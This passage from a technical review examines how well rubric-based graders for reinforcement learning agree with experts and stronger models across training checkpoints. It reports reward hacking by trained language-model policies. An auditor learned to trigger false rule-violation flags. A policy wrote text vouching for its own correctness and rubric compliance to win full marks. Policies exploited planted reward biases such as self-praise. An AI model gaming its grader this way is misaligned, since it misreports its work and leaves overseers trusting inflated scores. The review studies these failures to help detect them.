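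In 1993, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed an adjusted kappa equal to twice the agreement minus 1. This is raw agreement on another scale, so it gives 0.70 for both A and C. They also proposed reporting a prevalence index, TP − TN, and a bias index, which for a grader and an expert is FP − FN. The bias index is more useful here. It equals g − p, so when all criteria carry equal positive weight, it is the amount by which the reward overstates the experts' marks. In the first section's invented example, it rose from 0 to 0.15 while agreement barely changed.

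### AC1 and the replies to it

Kilem Gwet, a statistician, argued that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one verdict dominates. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) assumes that chance agreement arises only when at least one rater guesses, and that a guess leads to agreement half the time. The paper estimates how often raters guess from how evenly their verdicts split, using 4m(1 − m), where m is the raters' average share of "met" verdicts. Chance agreement is half of that, so e = 2m(1 − m). When almost every verdict is "met", the estimated rate of guessing is close to zero, and so is e.

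Gwet's main example has 125 cases. Both raters say yes to 118 and they disagree on the other 7, so they never both say no. They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet Scott's pi, which is closely related to kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this paradoxical because he would expect such raters to count as highly reliable. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

But suppose the first rater is the expert and the second is the grader. The grader passed both criteria that the expert marked as failed, so its specificity is zero. It also failed five others that the expert passed. For a team that relies on the grader to catch failures, a score near zero describes its performance better than 0.94.

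Vach and Gerke replied directly to Gwet in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They explain that the two measures compare observed agreement with conceptually different baselines and respond differently to prevalence. The measures can move in opposite directions.

Switching from kappa to AC1 can also make a grader look better than it is. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the labels that Landis and Koch attached to kappa values: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that these labels were arbitrary. By these labels, the grader in C would be "almost perfect" on AC1, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using them for AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality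 disorder diagnoses, agreement between one pair of raters was moderate by kappa (0.565) and substantial by AC1 (0.757) on the same ratings.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a third measure, the B-statistic, because it stays close to raw agreement when one verdict dominates. That is a drawback for re-validation, because the B-statistic is 0.73 for grader A and 0.83 for grader C, even though C is the worse grader.

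There is also a case for keeping kappa. In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988), Thompson and Walter accept that it depends strongly on prevalence, but conclude that in some circumstances it indicates how far classification errors weaken an observed association. Kappa's fall from A to B corresponds to a real loss. In A, the experts agree with 40 of the grader's 45 "not met" verdicts, but in B they agree with only 8 of 17. The experts therefore think the policy met more than half of the criteria on which it lost reward in B. Kappa is a reasonable measure of how useful the verdicts are at a given checkpoint, but it can't show whether the grader's error rates have changed.

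A grader's kappa against experts is easier to interpret alongside the experts' kappa with each other on the same answers, because prevalence affects both values. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) makes this comparison for language models that judge answers. On one dataset of human preferences, the best model reached a kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.920 for the human annotators. On another dataset, with three-level ratings, the best model's kappa was lower, at 0.620, but it exceeded the humans' 0.562.

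### Youden's J and the learning signal

Since J is the gap in average reward between meeting a criterion and failing it, the grader's pass rate is

g = (1 − specificity) + J × p

If the error rates stay constant, each point of real improvement raises the reward by J points. From A to B, the experts' pass rate rises by 40 points and the grader's by 28. If the criteria have similar error rates, a reward that rises faster than the experts' pass rate, as in the first section's example, is therefore evidence that the error rates have changed.

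Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO's division by the standard deviation does to this gap when the reward is a single pass or fail and errors are random. The average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by

J / √(g(1 − g))

In their simplest model, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, the share of bad answers b then shrinks at a rate proportional to

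[J / √(g(1 − g))] × [b(1 − b)]²

The factor b(1 − b) appears once because the update works by comparing good and bad answers, and again because a probability near 0 or 1 moves little for a given change in the model's internal scores. If J is positive, bad answers become rarer. If J is zero, their share drifts, and if J is negative, they eventually make up nearly all answers.

The formula still depends on prevalence. J is 0.70 in both A and B, but learning is almost six times slower in B because so few bad answers remain. Learning slows by another half from B to C.

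Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used unit tests rather than experts to determine which programs were correct, and flipped those verdicts at random. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy and trained for 1,410 steps with no KL penalty. Each result is an average over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | Accuracy after training |
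|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J, but J alone doesn't determine how well a run does. In the two runs with J at 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their predicted speeds late in training, but they predicted faster learning with the checker that had no false negatives, which did worse. The division by the standard deviation is a more likely explanation. At 12.8% accuracy, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 for the checker whose only errors are failing correct programs and 0.68 for the one whose only errors are passing incorrect programs.

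### Where the link to learning breaks down

Rad and colleagues predict that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, so a checker with a J of 0.5 would need roughly twice as many steps. Their runs were too short to confirm this. With a KL penalty, their theory instead predicts that the share of bad answers settles at a level that depends on J, and that a noisier grader leaves the policy closer to where it started.

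J also does little to reveal systematic errors. A phrase that always earns a pass but appears in only 1% of bad answers lowers J by at most 0.01, even if training later reinforces it. Gupta and Joshi also report a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it. If right and wrong answers were about equally common in that test, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, and random errors at that level should only have slowed learning.

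Unlike a pass-or-fail task, a rubric combines several criteria, and each one's expected contribution to the weighted sum scales with its own J. A criterion worth 10 points with a J of 0.3 influences the policy about as much as a perfectly marked criterion worth 3 points. One worth 5 points with a J of 0.9 counts for 4.5. If the two conflict, as completeness and brevity often do, the policy will favor the 5-point criterion, even though its developers valued the other more. Random errors can therefore change what a policy learns from a rubric, even when they have no pattern it can exploit.

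J can also be high for a grader that provides no signal. Suppose answers meet half of the criteria 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A grader could pass every criterion in the first half and fail every criterion in the second half without reading the answers. Its pooled agreement would be 90%, and its kappa and J would both be 0.80. But all answers to a given prompt would get the same reward, so every advantage in GRPO would be zero.

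The J that matters for training is J among answers to the same prompt. To estimate it, researchers can take pairs of these answers where the expert passes one and fails the other on a given criterion. J for those pairs is the share in which the grader passes the answer the expert passed, minus the share in which it passes the answer the expert failed. This requires experts to mark several answers per prompt at each checkpoint.

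### When specificity changes by itself

As the previous section showed, specificity can fall because training removes mainly the failures that the grader catches. Suppose there are two kinds of failure. The grader catches 95% of obvious ones, such as a missing dose, and 35% of subtle ones, such as a dose that is wrong for the patient's weight. Per 1,000 criteria:

| | Step 0 | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
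| Obvious failures | 375 | 8 |
| Subtle failures | 125 | 92 |
| Specificity | 80% | 40% |
| False positives | 100 | 60 |

These are the specificities of A and C, even though the grader catches the same share of each kind of failure as before and the policy makes fewer of both.

Exploitation could produce the same drop in specificity, so the number of false positives per 1,000 criteria is also worth checking. Here that number falls from 100 to 60. If it rises, the policy is producing more of the failures the grader misses, and experts should look at what those answers have in common.

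Gupta and Joshi describe a study that found this kind of shift outside training. A model checking answers without a reference solution rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from the strongest. They note that no one has measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

Expert mistakes also affect measured specificity more when failures are rare. Suppose an expert wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets. This lowers the grader's measured specificity from 80% to 79% at a prevalence of 50%, but to 69% at a prevalence of 90%. At 90%, 1.8 of every 11.8 criteria the expert marks as not met are mistakes, and the grader rightly passes most of them. Having a second expert check every criterion the first one fails would remove most of this error.

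### Making checkpoints comparable

The simplest adjustment is to reweight each checkpoint to a common prevalence p*. With sensitivity and specificity measured at that checkpoint, the adjusted agreement is

p* × sensitivity + (1 − p*) × specificity

At p* = 50%, this gives 85% for A and B and 65% for C, and kappa calculated from the reweighted table equals J. In C, the calculation multiplies each criterion the experts failed by 5 and each one they passed by 5/9. Half of the result therefore depends on 10 of every 100 criteria, which makes the adjusted figure much noisier than the raw one.

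Reweighting by prevalence doesn't correct for a change in the kinds of failure. To correct for that, experts need to record the kind of each failure as they mark. Researchers can then calculate specificity for each kind and average the results, using the proportions at step 0 as fixed weights. In the example with obvious and subtle failures, this gives 80% at both checkpoints. The method only works for kinds that still occur, and 8 obvious failures in 1,000 criteria are very few to estimate from.

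Reporting results separately for each kind of criterion is useful for the same reason. Criteria with negative points and criteria with two requirements each need their own table. Grading accuracy can also vary with the difficulty of the problem. The answer-checking model that Gupta and Joshi describe wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Yang and colleagues found that replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on one dataset but left it at about 77% on another.

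Readers can't make any of these adjustments if a study publishes only an agreement rate or a kappa. For example, Xie and colleagues report 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76. If the grader and the annotators passed similar shares of criteria, these figures imply that the annotators marked either about two-thirds or about one-third of criteria as met, but don't show which. The four counts of the two-by-two table at each checkpoint, split by kind of criterion, are enough to calculate every measure in this section. A second table that adds up points instead of counting criteria also shows how much of the reward the errors account for.

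## What human graders found before, during and after training

No one has published measurements of how well a rubric grader agrees with domain experts across successive checkpoints. People have repeatedly checked learned reward models during training, and a few recent teams have had people grade answers from before and after a run. The people who did this before-and-after grading were mostly students, the researchers themselves, or annotators whose backgrounds weren't stated.

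### Learned reward models

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) provide the clearest human evidence of over-optimization in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained several policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths. Paid labelers, who were trained in the task but were not subject experts, compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Under light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. Under heavier optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell. Gao and colleagues later measured this relationship in more detail, using a large model in place of human labelers.

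Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When both summaries in a pair came from models trained only on examples, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time. When both came from policies trained on human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with the labelers on 62% of pairs. ROUGE failed because it couldn't distinguish between the better summaries. The policies had not learned to exploit it, since it was not the reward.

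Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a related problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models were less well calibrated at high scores, meaning that the predicted chance of a crowd worker preferring an answer matched the workers' actual choices less closely. They attributed this to having too few comparisons between answers that good. In response, they collected new comparisons roughly every week on answers from their latest policies and retrained the reward model on them.

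Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it is never trained on answers from the newest policy. As Meta's policies improved, annotators rated a growing share of answer pairs as nearly equal, and the reward models were least accurate on those pairs.

These teams had to keep collecting human comparisons to train their reward models, so checking the models against people cost little extra. Rubric graders don't require this ongoing collection, which is much of their appeal and probably also why nobody has repeated these measurements for them.

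### Expert checks at a single stage

When experts have checked a rubric grader that a team later used, they have usually done so only once, to help the team choose it. Zhou and colleagues compared candidate graders with expert annotations on 940 criteria. Qwen3-32B reached a kappa of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.90. Larger graders generally agreed better with the experts, but the gains leveled off. The team then trained a policy with each candidate and compared the policies on medical benchmarks. This comparison tests how useful the graders are for training, but it doesn't show whether the experts would still agree with them at the end of training.

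In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked the grader after training. A doctor labeled 200 criteria on answers from the trained policy, and the team compared those labels with the verdicts of the training grader and of GPT-4.1. This is the closest anyone has come to an expert check of a rubric grader on its own policy's medical answers. Training also changed the policy substantially. The main experiments used no KL penalty, and an 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score, as graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 22.1 to 65.4. But because all 200 labels are for answers from the trained policy, they measure the grader's accuracy only after training and can't show whether it changed.

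For the middle of a run, the best evidence is still the pooled figure from the mathematics study by Xie and colleagues.

### Fewer right answers rejected after training

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) give separate human results for before and after training in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained models to answer short factual questions from memory, in a single phrase and without written reasoning. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the correct answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. This is simpler than applying a rubric, and roughly equivalent to marking one criterion with the correct answer supplied.

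Human annotators marked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, with 25 in each set for every combination of two models and two question collections. The reliability analysis does not describe the annotators' background. The team also ran five other graders on the same answers. The last two columns here were calculated from the published counts.

| Grader | Agreement before | Agreement after | Right answers passed before | Right answers passed after |
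|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (gave the reward) | 89% | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 93% | 77% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 91% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 95% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 96% | 91% | 94% |

At both stages, every disagreement was a false negative, in which a grader rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. The training grader's false negatives fell from 11 to 5, as one would expect when a policy gets no reward for right answers that its grader rejects. The researchers suggest that the trained models gave more definite answers, which are easier to mark. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by as much as the training grader did, which supports that explanation over the alternative that the policy merely learned Qwen's preferences. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly improved, so more definite answers can't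 fully explain the results for every grader.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is an example of the prevalence problem from the previous section. Its agreement fell by 2 points although it passed the same share of right answers. The grader made errors only on right answers, and the annotators accepted 64 answers after training, up from 56 before, so it had more chances to be wrong.

Even with no false positives, the reward overstated the improvement. The training grader passed 14 more answers after training, but the annotators accepted only 8 more. The other 6 came from correct answers that the grader would have failed earlier, so some of the apparent improvement in recall in this sample is due to more accurate grading.

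### What 100 answers per stage can rule out

Yang and colleagues argue that if the model had exploited the grader, the grader's agreement with people would have fallen. They take the rise in agreement from 89% to 95%, and the absence of false positives, as evidence against exploitation. The direction of the change is reassuring, but the sample is small. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 13.5 points.

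The number of false positives is also less certain than "none in 200" suggests. Only a wrong answer can produce one, and the annotators rejected just 44 answers before training and 36 after. When zero errors turn up in n chances, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit on the true rate is 6.6% before training and 8.0% after, so the rate could have risen from zero to several percent without being detected. For a single model and question collection, with about nine wrong answers after training, the limit is around 28%.

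A random sample of 100 answers is still enough to rule out a severe grading failure, such as the one in the decimal arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, where a checker that tolerated near misses ended up passing almost every wrong answer. The annotators would have noticed a failure like that at once. They would also probably have come across any trick that appeared in 3% of the trained policy's answers, since the chance of the sample including at least one case is 95%. For a trick in 1% of answers, the chance is 63%.

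A gradual decline in agreement is harder to detect. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 90% of answers before training. With 100 independent answers per stage, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a fall to 85%.

The choice of questions also matters, because Yue and Vance found that policies exploited their graders' mistakes far more on training questions than on new ones. The reliability analysis in *Beyond Reasoning* does not state whether the annotators saw answers to training questions or test questions. If they saw only answers to test questions, they could have missed wrong answers that the policy had memorized because the grader rewarded them. However, a grader that is given the correct answer should make fewer such mistakes.

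Pooling results across training stages usually hides a change in agreement, but not if overall agreement is high enough. In *InfoMem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to read long documents in pieces while keeping a short memory of what mattered. One hired undergraduate marked answers from the untrained model and two trained ones on CorpusQA, a test of questions about document collections. The undergraduate agreed with the grader, Kimi-K2.6, on 99.5% of the answers. If each model supplied a third of the answers and all the disagreements fell on one model, agreement for that model would still be about 98.5%, so any decline would be small.

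On a second test, LongMemEval, which asks about long conversations, the undergraduate marked answers from only one of the trained models. The undergraduate and the grader agreed on 96.8% of them, almost as high a rate as on the first test, but the grader had passed only 10% of the answers. The 3.2% in dispute could therefore include anywhere from none to about a third of its passes, because the published figure doesn't separate answers the grader wrongly passed from those it wrongly failed.

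These models were trained without Kimi-K2.6, and their reward for correct answers came from string matching. The CorpusQA result therefore can't show whether a grader stays accurate when a policy trains against it. It is still a useful control because it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a policy's answers harder to grade.

### False alarms that earned reward

The worst result from human grading comes from Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*. They trained a language model, the auditor, to pose as a customer and get a flight-booking assistant to break its operating rules. The assistant did not change during training. The auditor earned a reward when the assistant broke a rule, a smaller reward the second time it broke the same rule in a conversation, and none after that. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules, and a language model helped judge the other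 four.

Two members of the research team labeled 208 cases involving those four rules and disagreed on only one. On the remaining 207, the grader agreed with them 39.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. The team members found 42 violations. The grader flagged 159 cases, including 38 of those 42, which gives it a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 27% and a Youden's J of only 0.17.

Its accuracy also varied widely by rule. People confirmed 65% of its flags about failing to mention premium options, 18% of those about revealing internal pricing, 12% of those about not suggesting a round trip, and none of those about changing a booking without the customer's confirmation. The last rule was in the highest severity class, so flags about it earned the largest reward.

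Before the human study, the team had tested the grader only by running it repeatedly on 50 conversations. It gave each conversation the same label more than 90% of the time, but it was consistently wrong.

The 207 cases came from 85 evaluation conversations, but Mishra and colleagues don't say which checkpoint or training method produced them. The 39.6% therefore can't show that the grader got worse during training, because it may have been just as bad at step 0.

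Evidence of change comes from a program instead. The grader's flags for the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 over successive checkpoints of the auditor trained with GRPO, but a program that looked for booking changes without prior confirmation found none. The assistant seldom changed anything. It made 461 searches, six holds and three bookings during the evaluation of the final GRPO auditor. The auditor had apparently learned to produce conversations that the grader wrongly flagged. An auditor trained by a different method, which learns only from the best and worst attempt in each group, showed no such increase.

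Human graders showed on one batch of cases that the flags for this rule were false, and the program then tracked the same error through training at almost no cost. A rubric developer could combine human labels with a program in this way for any criterion that a program can check, such as whether an answer states a dose or stays under a word limit. People still need to check the program, because it can miss violations that depend on meaning.

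The language model's errors had little effect on the study's main result. When the team replaced its verdicts with those of programs, the best auditors were credited with exposing 11 of the 20 rules instead of 12, and no ranking changed. That measure counts each rule only once, so 302 false alarms about one rule affect it no more than a single false alarm would, whereas a reward that adds up points would count every one.

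### Why the results differ

| | Human graders | Stages | What the grader marked | Did its marks train the policy? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Two team members | Ten checkpoints, pooled | Rubric criteria in mathematics | Yes | 89.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Background not described | Before and after | Short answers against a key | Yes | 89%, then 95% |
| Han and colleagues, CorpusQA | One undergraduate | Before and after, pooled | Short answers against a key | No | 99.5% |
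| Mishra and colleagues | Two team members | Not stated | Rule violations in a conversation | Yes | 39.6% |

The reference answer is probably the most important difference. A grader that only has to decide whether two names refer to the same person can make few mistakes, and a policy that may write only one name has few ways to mislead it. The grader in *PROBE* had to decide whether an assistant should have offered something it didn't mention. Rubrics contain both criteria that are close to an answer key, such as "states that the maximum daily dose is 4 grams", and criteria that require judgment, such as "explains the risks clearly". Agreement could stay high on the first kind and fall sharply on the second within the same run.

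It also matters whether a grader is too strict or too lenient, because training tends to make a strict grader's mistakes rarer and a lenient grader's more common. The graders with an answer key were strict. Han and colleagues, for example, told theirs to fail any answer it was unsure about. The *PROBE* grader was lenient in giving reward. It rewarded 77% of cases, when people would have rewarded 20%. This fits the drop in false negatives in *Beyond Reasoning* and the rise in false alarms in *PROBE*.

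How much the policy can change during optimization seems to matter more than the amount of optimization. Even after about 625 steps (eight passes through 10,000 questions in batches of 128) with only a weak KL penalty, annotators found no false positives in the *Beyond Reasoning* run. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), where no clinician graded the answers, trained answers were four times as long as untrained ones. The share of physician-written criteria that a model from the training grader's family passed but a stronger model failed also rose, from about a quarter to nearly half.

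The human graders' expertise is the hardest factor to judge because the studies gave their graders easy questions. An undergraduate can compare an answer with a key as well as a professor can, and two researchers can apply written booking rules almost identically, particularly if they work on the same project. But physicians often disagree with each other, as they did in the HealthBench data. Even a very good rubric grader would therefore show much lower agreement in medicine, and a decline would be harder to separate from the physicians' own disagreements. Long, confident answers may also mislead human graders, which would make agreement look better than it should.

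These studies differ in all four respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. Marking the same answers from the same run against two kinds of criteria would at least separate the effect of a reference answer from the rest. Xie and colleagues' result suggests that a rubric grader can remain fairly accurate during training when the criteria concern steps in a mathematical solution. It is unknown whether that holds for medical advice or research plans. The doctor's 200 labels for *HuatuoGPT-3* could begin to help answer this only with a matching set from the untrained model.

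## Comparisons with stronger automatic graders across checkpoints

A stronger model can grade hundreds of answers at every checkpoint, and few teams could afford to pay experts to do the same. The detailed comparisons of rubric graders across checkpoints therefore use models as the reference. In the rubric studies below, only models graded the trained policies' answers.

### The exploitation rate

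Mahmoud and colleagues published the most complete series of these comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one in both medicine and science. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts per field. The training grader and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the answers using the same criteria and instructions.

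To follow the grader's errors, the team looked at criteria that the grader had just started to pass:

exploitation rate at checkpoint t = Σ(w × N × U) / Σ(w × N)

The sums run over every criterion of every prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader passes the criterion at checkpoint t but did not pass it 25 steps earlier. U is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the grader newly passes criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

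| Training grader | Field | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader's reward kept rising after the panel's reward had stopped. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The policy still finished well above its starting point by the panel's standard, so some of the improvement was real even though false credit also grew.

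Results were similar on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 conversations every 50 steps. The score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about 19% of its gain, although the paper's text reports 25%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

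The team repeated the medical run with the weak grader on versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned more reward from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the published confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

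### What the rate does and doesn't measure

The exploitation rate covers only newly credited criteria, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the reward is false. Many of these criteria may switch between pass and fail because each checkpoint produces a new answer.

A hypothetical policy that has stopped changing shows how much the two figures can differ. It meets each of 100 criteria 98% of the time. It never meets another 20, but the grader passes it on each of those half the time, while the panel never does. At any checkpoint, the grader gives about 98 correct passes and 10 false ones, so about 9% of its passes are false. Between two checkpoints, about 2 correct passes are new (100 × 0.98 × 0.02), as are 5 false ones (20 × 0.5 × 0.5). The exploitation rate, which is the share of new passes that are false, is therefore 5/7, or about 71%.

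The rate can therefore rise late in training because real gains have become stable and no longer count as new. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the measure as isolating what the policy is currently learning, which is too strong a claim for a plateau. The rate stayed flat under the strong grader, which suggests that flicker isn't the whole explanation. However, the policy trained with that grader was still improving, and new real passes keep the rate down. The fall in the panel's reward and in the HealthBench score is better evidence that something went wrong under the weak grader. Publishing the panel's rejections as a share of all passes, alongside the share for new passes, would show how much of the reward was false.

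### Which errors grew

To classify the wrongly credited criteria, the team gave GPT-5.4 each criterion with the graders' explanations and asked it to say in one sentence why the training grader had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types.

| Error by the training grader | Share |
|---|---|
| Passed an answer that met only one of two joint requirements | 32.9% |
| Checked only that the answer was on the right topic | 21.1% |
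| Inferred a statement that the answer never made | 17.9% |
| Accepted a claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6% |

Most of the remaining cases involved incomplete lists or a related concept in place of the required one. GPT-5.4 was also a panel member, so these reasons for rejecting a criterion are the panel's, and an expert might explain some cases differently.

The weak grader made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. The policies seem to have led the graders to make more of the errors they already made, rather than new kinds. If so, experts could learn before training which kinds of criteria to watch during re-validation.

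It also limits the gains from better instructions. The grading instructions already required every part of a criterion to be met, except for lists of examples, and half-met criteria still made up the largest group. Writing each requirement as its own criterion would probably help more.

### When the two scores move apart

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran a similar comparison with a simpler measure. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a single reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to prompts from two benchmarks outside the training data. These were HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 medical prompts and criteria written by physicians, and ResearchQA, a set of research questions from which they used 368 prompts.

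In the medical run with the largest model, both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. The reference score then declined while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On the training prompts, the reward averaged 98% late in the run.

The other runs followed the same pattern. In this table, "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, and "excess" is how many points the training grader's score was above the reference score in that period.

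| Policy | Medicine: peak | Late | Excess | Science: peak | Late | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 |

A peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, so comparing it with a later average exaggerates the decline. Noise could explain part of the 3 to 5 points lost in medicine, but it is unlikely to explain the 16 to 22 points lost in science.

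The team argues that a fixed bias in either grader can't explain these curves. A grader that is always 10 points too generous shifts its curve up by 10 points but doesn't change its shape. The argument also rules out constant error rates, because the pass rate of any grader with a positive Youden's J would then rise and fall with the true pass rate, so the two graders' scores would have to move together.

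This assumes that all criteria have similar error rates. The curves could also separate if the policy improved on criteria that GPT-4o-mini marks well and got worse on criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks well. Even when error rates do change, the gap doesn't show which grader's changed, and the team concedes that the comparison alone can't rule out a reference grader whose errors shift with the policy. That is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran into the length limit.

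A breakdown by criterion at step 600 shows that the training grader erred mainly by passing criteria that the reference grader failed. These errors affected 37.3% of all criteria in the late period of the largest model's science run, while the reverse error never affected more than 3.1%. If shares of points are treated as shares of criteria, the reference grader failed about half of all criteria, and the training grader also failed only about 25% of those (its specificity).

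The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the largest model's reference score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. At step 600, the training grader's pass rates with and without the remedy were within 1.3 points of each other, so a developer with only those scores would have seen little difference between the policies. The reference grader's pass rates differed by up to 3.6 points in medicine and 7.3 in science.

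*Rubric Dropout* isn't fully independent of the work by Mahmoud and colleagues. The two studies come from Scale AI, share an author, and use rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub. Both also used GPT-4o-mini as a training grader, so they show that GPT-4o-mini's problem recurs with other policies and another reference, but not how common the problem is among graders.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

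Giving a grader a stricter instruction can sometimes expose its error without a stronger model. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this with its training grader, Qwen3-32B.

The study compared two ways to prepare a policy for rubric training. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy imitates finished answers by a larger model that is given the rubric. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the larger model, also given the rubric, assigns to each next word. Reinforcement learning followed in both cases.

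On science questions, the fine-tuned policy increasingly wrote about how good its answers were. In one answer to a physics problem, it described a derivation and stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to an answer in which the distilled policy worked through the equations.

At step 600, a keyword search found such language in 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's answers and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. The team had Qwen3-32B regrade only those answers and instructed it not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone.

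| Policy | Original score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distilled | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The fine-tuned policy's flagged answers lost about 0.57 points on average. The grader could evidently detect missing content when prompted to check for it, so its earlier failure to do so was at least partly due to its original instructions.

The comparison is uneven because the distilled policy had so few flagged answers that its small loss shows little about how the stricter instruction treats honest answers. Some of the fine-tuned policy's loss may also come from excessive strictness. The size of the correction also varies. In the paper's final comparison on these science questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer and had to quote supporting text for criteria about content. It gave fine-tuned policies with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters scores of 0.682 and 0.815,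 both far above 0.404. The difference could come from the grader or the choice of checkpoint.

The fine-tuned policy had learned from answers written to satisfy a rubric, so it probably began with more of this language. This likely origin of the habit fits the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which policies most readily exploited phrases that were already common before training.

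### Biases planted on purpose

In all of these studies, nobody knows the grader's errors in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed that uncertainty by building the error themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were specific words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular format. Qwen3.5-27B supplied the rubric score and also detected the feature, and the policy was Qwen3-4B. The team tried each feature on a set of instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, which makes the eight settings that Gupta and Joshi count in their survey.

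In the six settings where the policy exploited the bonus, the reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, training raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

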